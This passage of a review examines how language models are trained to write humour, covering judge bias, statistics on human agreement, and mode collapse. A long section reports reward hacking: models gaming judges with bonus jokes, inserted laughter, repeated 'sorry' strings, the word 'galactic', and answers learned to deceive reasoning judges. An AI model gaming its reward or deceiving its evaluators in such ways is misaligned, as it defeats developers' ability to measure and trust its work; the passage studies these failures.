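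A simpler explanation is that offline GRPO partly trained the student to imitate jokes that SFT had left out. To remove the supposed skew, Ajayi and Mitra replaced the advantages with evenly spaced values based on rank. This also made the weights more equal, and the student got much worse. The middle column below is an estimate from their formulas and the printed ranking, and the last column gives Llama's ratings on 50 headlines.

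| Training | Weight on jokes ranked 11th to 24th | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top ten | 0% | 1145 |
| Offline GRPO | about 24% | 1094 |
| Offline GRPO with rank-based values | about 34% | 955 |

The more weight the weaker jokes had, the lower the student's rating. This is weak evidence about ordinary GRPO, because GRPO makes below-average attempts less likely instead of imitating them.

### Why DPO may have had little to add

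SFT had already trained on the chosen jokes, because they all came from each prompt's top five and SFT used the top ten. Pan and colleagues found that, in one setting, DPO mostly trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. If the same is true of jokes, SFT had already provided most of the benefit that DPO could offer.

Only the rejected jokes in HumorGen were new, and they were the less successful work of two larger models, not the student's own. Making them less likely has little effect on a student that would rarely have written them. When Chen and colleagues improved their pun writers with DPO, the rejected sentences in the humour stage were the model's own failures, so training acted on mistakes it was making.

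The student seems to have memorised the winning jokes in its training pairs without learning to recognise new ones. DPO's loss starts at 0.693, which corresponds to giving the chosen joke a 50% chance of being preferred. By the end of training, the loss on the training pairs had fallen to 0.512, or a 60% chance. On pairs that Ajayi and Mitra had held back, the lowest loss was 0.742, or 48%.

This reading assumes that the reference was the SFT model, which it may not have been. Some training software gets the reference by switching off the newly trained weights, and if that left the original Qwen model, the loss would not have started at 0.693. The reading is also doubtful because the note-writing student's ratings mostly rose, even though its lowest held-back loss was slightly worse still, at 0.756.

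Whatever the student learned may have had more to do with style than with humour. Qwen 2.5 32B's jokes averaged about 55 words, compared with 38 for Kimi K2's, and Qwen supplied 59.6% of the rejected jokes but only 40.9% of the chosen ones. If the two teachers' jokes were matched at random, someone who could tell the teachers apart and always chose Kimi would pick the winner in about 59% of pairs without judging how funny the jokes were.

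The resulting difference in length is small, about three words per joke on average. Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can turn a small difference into a huge one, but the few jokes Ajayi and Mitra print suggest this didn't happen here. For the three headlines with a joke from both plain students, the DPO student's joke is longer each time, by 12 to 23 words. Three examples prove little, and average lengths over all 400 prompts would settle the question.

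Persona predicts which joke wins better than the teacher does. Always choosing the neurotic, the absurdist and the cynic over the other three personas would pick the winner in about 70% of pairs. That preference might be worth learning if people also find anxious rambling funnier than wordplay, but the only evidence that they do is Llama's judgements. Among 24 jokes about Denzel Washington giving up films, Llama ranked an 85-word monologue about popcorn buckets and becoming a mime second, and a 17-word joke that "even he's tired of seeing Denzel Washington on a screen" 23rd. Training on these pairs would steer a model away from puns, even if its developer wanted them.

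### The same judge labels and grades

Llama chose the jokes for SFT, labelled the pairs for DPO and then graded the results. A student that had only learned which jokes Llama prefers would therefore be graded as funnier. This casts more doubt on SFT's 485-point gain than on DPO's lack of one, because a biased grader should have favoured DPO too. The next step, training a model directly on a judge's score, gives the model even more opportunity to exploit the judge.

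The second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, provides a partial check. It was not used to choose the data, and it put 98 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as Llama (a Kendall correlation of 0.867). But many of those pairs are easy to rank, such as GPT-5 against an untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen 2.5 72B also belongs to the same family as the student and one of the teachers. Above all, two judges can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement can't show whether people would laugh.

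Ajayi and Mitra tested that with three volunteers, who chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, and Llama matched the majority on 58.3%. Ajayi and Mitra say this is well above chance.

How impressive 58.3% is depends on whether the volunteers could call a tie, because random votes would match less often with three possible answers than with two. They probably couldn't, since the instructions were to vote for the funnier joke and didn't mention ties. With a tie option, three people could also have given three different answers, leaving a pair without a majority. But 58.3% is exactly 35 out of all 60 pairs, which suggests that no pair was excluded for that reason.

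In that case, the results are compatible with chance:

- Three people tossing coins would all agree on 25% of pairs, or 15 of the 60. The volunteers agreed on 19, and coins would do at least that well about 15% of the time.
- A judge tossing a coin would match the majority on 30 pairs. Llama matched it on 35, and a coin would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

The 95% interval for Llama's agreement with the majority is about 46% to 70%. If the true rate is 58%, a test would need roughly 280 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

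Llama agreed with 52.4% of the individual votes, which makes the result look weaker. Together with the earlier figure, this implies that it matched the volunteers on only about 9 of the 19 pairs where all three agreed, and matched the majority on about 26 of the 41 where they split two to one. A judge that had picked up a shared sense of humour should do best when people are unanimous.

The volunteers may have shared few preferences for a judge to detect. On average, two of them chose the same joke about 54% of the time. They were master's students in computing, and Ajayi and Mitra had selected them from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another on a practice task. So this test can't show that Llama is a bad judge of jokes. It also can't show whether people prefer the DPO student to the SFT student, because only five of the 60 pairs compared them.

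### An agreement score that coin tosses can reach

Ajayi and Mitra also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412 for the volunteers and Llama together, which they call moderate agreement. That seems impossible given the other figures, since people who agree on 54% of two-way choices should have an alpha below 0.1.

The explanation is probably in how they labelled the votes. For the similar test in HumorRank, Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model instead of as "first joke" or "second joke". Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs overall. With nine models appearing equally often, it assumes that two people would agree by chance one time in nine, as if they could vote for any model in any pair. In fact they see only two jokes at a time, so coin tosses agree half the time. The formula then gives

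(0.5 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.44

With the mix of models in HumorGen's 60 pairs, coin tosses would score about 0.38. The volunteers' actual choices would score about 0.42, close to the paper's 0.412.

The same applies to the alpha of 0.416 for the three people who judged 90 pairs for HumorRank. Usually, that alpha would mean that two people agreed about 71% of the time. With model names as labels, it means that they agreed about half the time, although the option to call a tie lowers the figure a little. Neither alpha is comparable with HaHackathon's 0.124 for funniness ratings, and neither is evidence that people agree more when they compare jokes than when they rate them.

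HumorRank's main argument for trusting its judge is that Llama agreed with two of the people about as well as those two agreed with each other. If everyone agrees at close to the rate of coin tosses, matching that rate is very weak evidence that the judge is reliable. The two model judges had an alpha of 0.505 on these pairs, or roughly 57% agreement. They chose the same winner in 82.9% of all 25,200 comparisons in the tournament, where many pairs were lopsided.

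### Models agree with one another more than with people

Fettach and colleagues ran a larger test of models' taste in humour using Cards Against Humanity. Five models each chose the funniest of ten cards. Any two models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, but none matched the human player's choice in more than 18% of rounds.

Differences in individual taste could explain part of this gap. If people's tastes vary around an average and every model's choices follow that average, the models will agree with one another more than with any individual. Each round also had only one human player, so nobody knows how often two people would pick the same card. But always choosing the most popular card would have matched players more often than any of the models did, so the models seem to share something other than the average player's taste.

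Fettach and colleagues identified some of the models' shared preferences. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. All five picked cards about politics and society about half as often as people did. Card order also affected the choices, with Grok 4 favouring the last position and DeepSeek-V3.2 the third. A simple formula using only each card's topic and position, without the sentence it had to complete, predicted Grok's choice 36% of the time.

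Pooling several model judges would therefore not remove a bias that most of them share, such as the preference for bodily humour. The pilot tests for HumorRank also suggest that models share preferences. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B all picked the same winner in 79 of 180 comparisons, or 44%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Ajayi and Mitra considered this too little agreement and rejected all four as judges.

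Models don't always share that taste. Winter and Lakhany built every possible choice between two answer cards from a family edition of the game, 5,456 in all. In 244 of them, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 consistently preferred opposite cards. The true number of disagreements is probably higher, because Winter and Lakhany discarded any case where a model's choice changed or followed the order of the cards. If a developer labelled those 244 cases once with each model, every answer chosen in one set would be rejected in the other, and the experiment doesn't show which set people would prefer.

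*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared models with people directly, using oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's at 0.441 for relevance but only 0.224 for overall funniness. The models also gave high marks to answers unrelated to the prompt, which people consistently found unfunny. The models scored each answer on its own, a method that also worked badly in HumorRank's pilots, so comparing answers might have worked better.

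### The case for synthetic jokes

Jokes collected online rarely come with a prompt. Synthetic data avoid this problem because two teacher models can write 24 jokes for any prompt. Training the plain student took about 7 minutes for SFT and under 19 for DPO, on a single type of data-centre chip. Ranking the candidate jokes took much longer, about 132 hours on a node of those chips.

They can also transfer a good deal of skill, if both model judges are even roughly right about how much the student improved after SFT. It is less clear that Ajayi and Mitra are right to credit the personas. To test that, they would need to train another student on 24 jokes per prompt from the same teachers without personas.

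HumorGen tested human jokes by further training the SFT student on 998 jokes by the comedian Shaun Eli. The student's rating from Llama fell from 1128 to 666, hardly better than before any training. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between jokes written to perform on stage and jokes written to read. A performer can use timing, tone and the audience's reaction, which are all lost in a transcript.

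This explanation is reasonable, but there are others. The source they cite is a page of topical jokes under the heading "Expired comedy", and a joke about old news may not be funny without the news. The student may also have defaulted to a stock form that this judge ranks low. All five examples they print from the retrained student are riddles of the form "Why did…? Because…", which they describe as the typical structure of stand-up, though it is at least as typical of language models. One of the teachers wrote a riddle of this kind about Denzel Washington, and Llama ranked it last of the 24.

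The comparison was also lopsided, with 998 jokes from one person against 12,000 that Llama had picked for their quality. It shows that adding a small, poorly matched set of human jokes can do serious damage. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that synthetic data beat human-written jokes for training, but supporting that would require equal numbers of both for the same prompts, with people as judges. In the pun studies, the human-written chosen answers did fit their prompts, and training helped.

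Synthetic ratings have had some success outside HumorGen. Arora and colleagues trained a small ranking model on ratings from the model that wrote the jokes, and their system came second in Chinese in MWAHAHA. People also helped choose the jokes, so the ranking model alone doesn't explain the result.

A developer could keep Ajayi and Mitra's cheap method of generating jokes but replace the model's doubtful judgements with human ones. Models would still write two dozen jokes for each prompt, now including some by the student model. The 6,000 pairs would need at least 6,000 human judgements, or 30,000 with five people per pair. Humor Arena released 2,543 comparisons, so the job would be large but possible. The human judgements would also show how many of Llama's 6,000 choices people would reverse.

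## Reinforcement learning on a judge's score: jokes that please the judge

HumorGen collected all of its judge's training labels before DPO began. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps scoring new jokes throughout training. Eventually, the model writing the jokes produces something the judge overrates, gets a high score for it and starts producing more of it. The score then rises while the writing stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

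### Jokes for GPT-4.1

In 2025, a blogger used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would score highly. At first, the blogger asked GPT-4.1 only to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen was soon repeating classic jokes over and over. Classic jokes are often funny, so the high scores weren't necessarily wrong, but the blogger hadn't asked GPT-4.1 to consider whether a joke was new.

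The blogger then wrote a more detailed rubric that also scored originality. The scores rose, and Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen also began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship added got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

The blogger decided that originality now counted for too much, so the next version asked GPT-4.1 for a single funniness score and told it to keep originality in mind. The scores rose again, to as high as 9 out of 10, but the blogger didn't find the top-scoring jokes funny, including one about a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 seemed to overrate jokes in which the devil swindles people. The blogger went back to an earlier version of the joke-writing model and trained it again, but the new top-scoring joke was also absurd.

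This was an informal demonstration without a human study, so the evidence that the jokes were bad is the opinion of the blogger and a few readers. The readers' tests suggest that the score depended heavily on the wording of the request. One reader asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to rate a winning joke and got 6 out of 10. When the reader told Claude that it would see good and bad jokes and should be completely honest, it gave the joke 3. Another reader tried something similar and got 7.

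### Predicted laughter as a reward

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, cites the blogger's experiment and tries to reward humour without asking a model for a score. Two models chat about a shared office job, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. One, the partner, sometimes teases, jokes, complains, swears or points out an odd detail. The other, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, is being trained. It is instructed to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and the instructions don't mention being funny.

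A third model, the audience, then continues the conversation in the partner's place. Larson measures the probability that the audience's reply begins with laughter and converts it into a humour score called taste. The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 (a chance of one in 100 million or less) to 1 (certain laughter).

Larson tried to cheat this score and found that adding "Haha!" to a reply typically made laughter about 580 times as likely. Larson therefore removed laughter from the trained model's replies before the audience model saw them. The audience model was still more likely to laugh if the partner had laughed earlier, whatever the trained model had contributed. This raised taste by 0.10 per turn, so Larson removed the partner's laughter too.

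The filter works only on the expressions it covers. "Haha!" and "lol" no longer helped, but "(laughs)" still made laughter about 8 times as likely, and "xD" and three emoji each made it 80 to 270 times as likely. The trained model hardly ever used "xD" or those emoji, so they can't explain its results. Partial fixes have worked less well for other developers. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model earned high scores from a small judge with long replies, repeated lines and several alternative replies in brackets. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new tricks.

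Larson also tested a reward for surprise. A program predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then accepted the real reply if its meaning was far from the first prediction but closer to the second. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled. A fluency check, which measured how probable a language model found the wording, identified the shuffled replies perfectly. But a later combination of the two checks also rejected some witty replies and failed other tests, so Larson dropped both.

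Larson doesn't print the rejected replies. A likely reason for the mistakes is that a fluency check penalises improbable words. A witty reply often depends on such a word, as Horvitz and colleagues suggested about headlines.

### What "certified retention" measures

Larson's main result is a rise of 0.0903 in a score called certified retention, which has nothing to do with keeping users. For each conversation, it is

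F × (1 − S) × (1 + T/2) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S is how badly the model repeats itself and T is taste. B is 1 unless a reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, in which case B is 0 and so is the whole conversation's score.

Larson compared the model before and after training, using 1,000 conversations with the same starting conditions. The average score rose from 0.652 to 0.742. The number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Taste rose by only 0.0092, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015. By the formula, this adds about 0.003 to the combined score, so nearly all the improvement came from staying on topic, repeating less and avoiding forbidden characters.

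Two repeats with fresh conversations gave similar gains in the combined score, but the taste score missed its target both times. In an earlier run, Larson had given taste 60% of the weight in the training reward, and the taste score rose by 0.0032. When Larson rescored the same conversations with both speakers' laughter removed, the gain shrank to 0.0001.

Once Larson had closed the main loopholes, the model showed little sign of becoming funnier. Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach conversational humour, because the audience model's laughter may be a poor measure of it. No panel of people rated the conversations.

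Larson also considered a judge trained on human ratings from the *New Yorker* caption contest. It learned to rank new captions, but its rankings of office conversation tended to go against the audience model's. In an informal review, Larson agreed with the audience model more often, and didn't use the caption judge for training. A judge trained on ratings of one kind of joke may be of little use for another.

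### A judge trained on people's preferences

In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lange (2026) used a caption judge for the task it was trained on. The judge was a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs of *New Yorker* captions. Lange built the pairs from readers' ratings much as Zhang and colleagues had, but required the two average ratings to differ by at least 1.5 times their combined standard error (a measure of how uncertain the averages are) instead of three times. On new cartoons, the judge picked the higher-rated caption 65% of the time.

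Lange added a second reward based on the same theory of incongruity and resolution that Vural and colleagues used. One half measures surprise, which is how improbable the caption is under a language model given a description of the cartoon. The other half measures relevance, which is how well the model can recover the description from the caption. A caption that merely describes the drawing should score badly on surprise, and an unrelated caption should score badly on relevance.

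Lange first trained the caption model, Qwen3-4B, with SFT on the top tenth of the human captions, then used GRPO with the judge's score, the surprise and relevance reward, or both. At a low learning rate, which makes each update small, the model's captions for more than 70% of cartoons were identical before and after GRPO.

At higher learning rates, the writer gave the same answer to all 44 test cartoons. Some versions wrote "sorry" 44 times in a row, and another wrote "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". The judge rated these answers higher than the SFT model's 44 different captions. The surprise and relevance reward, which Lange had hoped would prevent this, caused the same problem at a learning rate ten times lower.

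To check that the training method worked, Lange rewarded the model only for writing captions above a minimum length, and that reward rose by 26%. Lange also tried larger groups of captions, a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a writer that could see the drawings, but these didn't help. Lange concludes that the reward is at fault. But each learning rate tested was ten times the previous one, so a rate in between may work.

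The judge's mistakes suggest what it had learned. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, readers preferred "Pachydermatologists", but the judge scored the blander "I prefer it to the spray" higher. It also gave lower scores to captions with an @ sign, which usually came with the contestant's name.

Lange's second task, replacing one word in a news headline to make it funny, shows the weakness more clearly. Changing "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline about Puerto Rican migration scored 0.4 out of 3 with people and 2.94 with the judge. Changing "Coke" to "comb" in a headline about a butler bringing Donald Trump a Coke scored 2.6 with people and 0.23 with the judge. The judge rewarded words for being out of place, whether or not they made a joke. It was much weaker than the caption judge, with 57% accuracy on new pairs of headlines.

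Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings.

| Source of caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Model after SFT | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Model after SFT and GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% |

People preferred the human caption to the GRPO caption 79% of the time, whereas the judge picked the same model's captions over human ones in about 60% of comparisons. Part of this gap arises because the people saw human captions from the top tenth, while the judge saw a wider sample. People ranked the GRPO captions about level with the SFT captions, which won 51.8% of those comparisons. This is unsurprising, since the GRPO captions came from the model trained at the low learning rate.

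### Why comparisons don't prevent exploitation

The blogger's judge gave scores and Lange's learned from pairs, but in both cases training kept pushing the writer towards whatever the judge rewarded. Choosing between scores and comparisons is separate from choosing whether the writer trains on fixed data or keeps producing new text for a judge.

Training a judge on comparisons doesn't prevent exploitation, because a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives a score to any text. Lange's judge learned from pairs of captions that people wrote for a contest. Those pairs gave it no basis for scoring "sorry" repeated 44 times, so its score for that string was unreliable, and GRPO steered training towards text that the judge scored too high.

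A stronger writing model had the same problem with stories. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained it using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between stories. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the writing model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

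Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by having another model read a sample of stories every five steps, look for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and write penalties for them. With these penalties, the benchmark score ended at 60.5. In a separate test on counselling conversations, retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not prevent reward hacking. Lange also failed to fix the judge by adding nonsense captions, each scored zero, to its training data. The judge got worse at ranking human captions and still preferred the repeated "sorry" to real ones.

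A developer could instead have the judge compare new jokes during training. This avoids some problems with scores, such as a judge that gives nearly every joke a 70. But if the judge favours the longer of two jokes, the writer's new jokes can keep being preferred as long as each is longer than its last attempt, whereas a score out of 10 stops rising at 10. Style also sways model judges more when they compare jokes than when they score them. In one test by Tripathi and colleagues, a confident tone worked best on the larger judges, while wordiness often worked on the smaller ones. A writer in training would only have to learn whichever style worked on its own judge.

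A better judge may not be enough either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models against model judges and had a stronger model grade the results. Models trained with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first eventually got worse grades from the stronger model. Those trained with a judge that reasoned first got very good grades, but only because they had learned to write answers that deceive judges. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred one 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Training with judges that compared answers produced similar results. A second model's approval, which HumorGen used as a check, is therefore weak evidence that a model's writing has improved.

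### Tests of comparisons as rewards

Some developers still report that comparisons make better rewards for writing. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that they reduce reward hacking such as padding. *Writing-RL* (2025) rewards a model for beating a strong reference text. It always puts the model's text second to make winning harder, since model judges tend to favour whichever text comes first.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a model, mostly on Chinese writing tasks. They trained one model on scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model. They trained another on comparisons, in which a judge critiqued each answer alongside another of the model's answers to the same prompt, then chose the better one. The model trained on scores often ended its answers by explaining how well they met the request. In the model trained on comparisons, these explanations were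 86% shorter and the answers as a whole were 31% shorter.

The comparing judge produced the better writer on the researchers' own test, even though it predicted people's preferences less accurately. On one set of creative writing, it was right 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the reward model. A judge's accuracy on existing pairs therefore doesn't show how reliable it will be once a model is trained on its judgements. Public benchmarks can fail in the same way. The model trained on scores sometimes wrote gibberish, yet it beat the model trained on comparisons on WritingBench.

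When Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had already been through SFT, people saw much less difference. Of 166 answers, they judged 28 better with comparisons, 18 worse and 120 about the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Besides the type of label, the two methods also differed in their training algorithm and in that the comparing judge wrote out its reasoning.

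*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the algorithm and judge largely the same but changed how the judge's verdicts became rewards. Its models wrote research reports, not fiction or jokes. These are the overall marks out of 100.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Best method using scores | 42.8 | 50.7 |
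| Every answer compared with every other | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Comparing every pair beat scoring after one pass but not after two. The tournaments did best, though Yang and colleagues tried ten versions, and the worst got only 41.2 after one pass. The same model judged in training and graded the final reports, so the writers may have learned to please it.

### Fixed pairs and repeated rounds

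DPO on fixed pairs limits the model's search for jokes that please a judge, because its new jokes aren't scored during training. The model may still drift into odd text, but it isn't rewarded for it. If no chosen joke in the data consists of one repeated word, the model can't learn that a judge would score such jokes highly.

The model can still learn biases in the pairs and exaggerate them, as Geng and colleagues found with bold headings. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), answers grew much longer as DPO went on, while their win rate fell substantially. It is therefore still necessary with fixed data to stop early and read what the model writes.

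A model trained only on a fixed set of comparisons gets no feedback on its own jokes, so it can't learn which of its new habits are bad. Developers therefore often repeat DPO in rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a judge picks the better and worse ones, and the model trains on those pairs. Each round is still ordinary DPO on fixed data, but because the model writes the candidates, anything the judge overrates can become a chosen answer, and the model will produce more of it in the next round. With enough rounds, this becomes the same search for answers the judge prefers as in reinforcement learning, but in larger steps.

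Lange tried this with captions. In each round, the model wrote 50 captions per cartoon. Lange ranked them by the judge's score combined with the surprise and relevance reward, then paired the 12 best with the 12 worst. The first round raised the combined reward slightly, almost entirely through surprise and relevance, and the second and third rounds lost most of that gain.

The captions generated for new pairs had also gone wrong in ways the normal test didn't reveal. Nothing in the combined reward required coherent English. Lange tested at a temperature of 0.8, where the captions looked fine. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 1.0, the captions became two and a half times as long, and at 0.7 they turned into a jumble of languages.

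A few rounds of training don't always lead to reward hacking. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no sign of it after two rounds on general requests, with a reward model choosing the preferred answers. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes fewer than ten rounds on fixed data as much safer than scoring new answers throughout training. Lange's judge may have been too weak for even three rounds.

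A developer who wants several rounds of training could have people judge the new pairs. With 12 pairs for each of Lange's 140 training cartoons, a round would need 1,680 judgements, far fewer than HumorGen's 6,000 pairs. People would reject a caption that jumbled several languages the first time it appeared, and the next round would train the model away from it.

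## Repeated jokes: how preference training narrows what a model writes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. One of the wordings sometimes produced several jokes, so they collected 1,008. More than 90% of these were the same 25 jokes. The most common, about a scarecrow who was "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times, and the top four made up half of the total. All 25 were old jokes that a web search would find.

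Mode collapse is a model's tendency to repeat a few answers when many would do. Pairwise comparisons do little to discourage it, because a rater comparing two jokes can see which is funnier but not whether the model has already given one of them to other people.

Later models still repeat jokes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the group that studied *New Yorker* captions) show five requests for a joke about drinking that all produced versions of a joke about scientists who don't trust atoms. That joke was fourth on the 2023 list. Five requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke word for word. They also had ten models write 30 jokes on each of 100 topics and scored the variety from 0 to 100 by how much the jokes differed in meaning. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 17 and GPT-4.1 scored 27. Two reasoning models scored much higher, with 49 for OpenAI's o3 and 56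 for DeepSeek-R1.

Two studies from late 2026 measured repetition in other kinds of writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined character names in stories by 20 models. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time. Two of ChatGPT's jokes from 2023, also picked at random, would match at least 7% of the time.

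### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who choose between answers. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar or easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency typicality bias.

To test this, they measured how familiar a text sounds by the probability that a base model assigns to it. A base model has learned from a huge body of general writing but has had no further training. They then took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness couldn't explain why people found one more helpful.

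People tended to prefer the answer to which the base model gave a higher probability. When an answer's advantage in average log-probability per token rose by one standard deviation, its odds of being preferred rose by 42% or 47%, depending on the base model. In four other preference data sets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labelled one of these data sets, so model judges may have the same bias.

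There is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with a base model's probabilities, but weaker evidence that this correlation reflects a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. These data sets also consist mostly of general requests and summaries. People rating jokes may look for the unexpected, which would weaken or even reverse the correlation.

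### From a slight bias to a stock joke

Zhang and colleagues write the reward that raters' choices imply as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. They put this into the formula for the best model that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β). Since e^((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref^(α/β), the result is

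π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If several jokes are equally funny, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. The best model then raises each joke's reference probability to a power above one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose three equally funny jokes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is two, and the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by that total gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

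| Power | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 6.7 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |

Squaring each joke's probability, then rescaling so that they sum to one, raises the chance of hearing the same joke twice in a row from 46% to 65%, although nobody thinks joke A is funnier than the others.

The last row overstates the narrowing because it puts the HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, straight into the formula with β at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, dividing 0.57 by 20 gives an α of about 0.03 and a power of about 1.3. The measured bias therefore predicts a moderate narrowing rather than a collapse onto one joke.

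Even a weak bias can matter for humour, however, because jokes differ enormously in probability. The atom joke appears many times in a base model's training data, and the model might give it a million times the probability of a new joke on the same subject. With α at 0.03, the new joke would have to be good enough to win 60% of unbiased comparisons with the old one to draw level. With α at 0.1, it would have to win 80%. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that a joke often depends on an improbable word, and the bias penalises improbable words.

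Collecting more pairs from the same raters doesn't help, because if most of them share a preference, more data only gives a more precise estimate of it. One possible remedy is to pair jokes that a base model finds about equally likely. The bias then adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels out when DPO subtracts one from the other.

### How much of the narrowing comes from DPO?

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. So SFT removed more variety than DPO, which roughly halved what remained.

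Other evidence is mixed about which training stage reduces variety most. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which each stage from SFT to preference training made models' output less varied, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models lost most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO.

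Even without typicality bias, preference training can cause repetition by pooling the choices of different audiences. Sometimes the cause is simply the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe research that traced one model's frequent use of a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. A developer whose model keeps telling the scarecrow joke should therefore first check the training data for material about scarecrows.

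### Asking for several jokes at once

The easiest remedy is to change the request rather than the model. In verbalised sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most likely response to any request, so it answers "tell me a joke" with a stock joke, but "tell me five jokes" with a list that has to contain five different ones. Asking for probabilities should bring the answers closer to the range that the base model learned.

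The table gives their variety scores for jokes.

| Model | One joke per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4 | 59.0 | 67.2 |
| o3 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. Requesting "another joke" in the same conversation also raised GPT-4.1's automatic variety score, to 56.6. Human ratings largely agreed with the automatic score. People rated pairs of jokes by the open model Qwen3-235B from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the averages were 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. With only 30 pairs per method, the last two averages are too close to tell apart.

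*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them in up to 100 attempts, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

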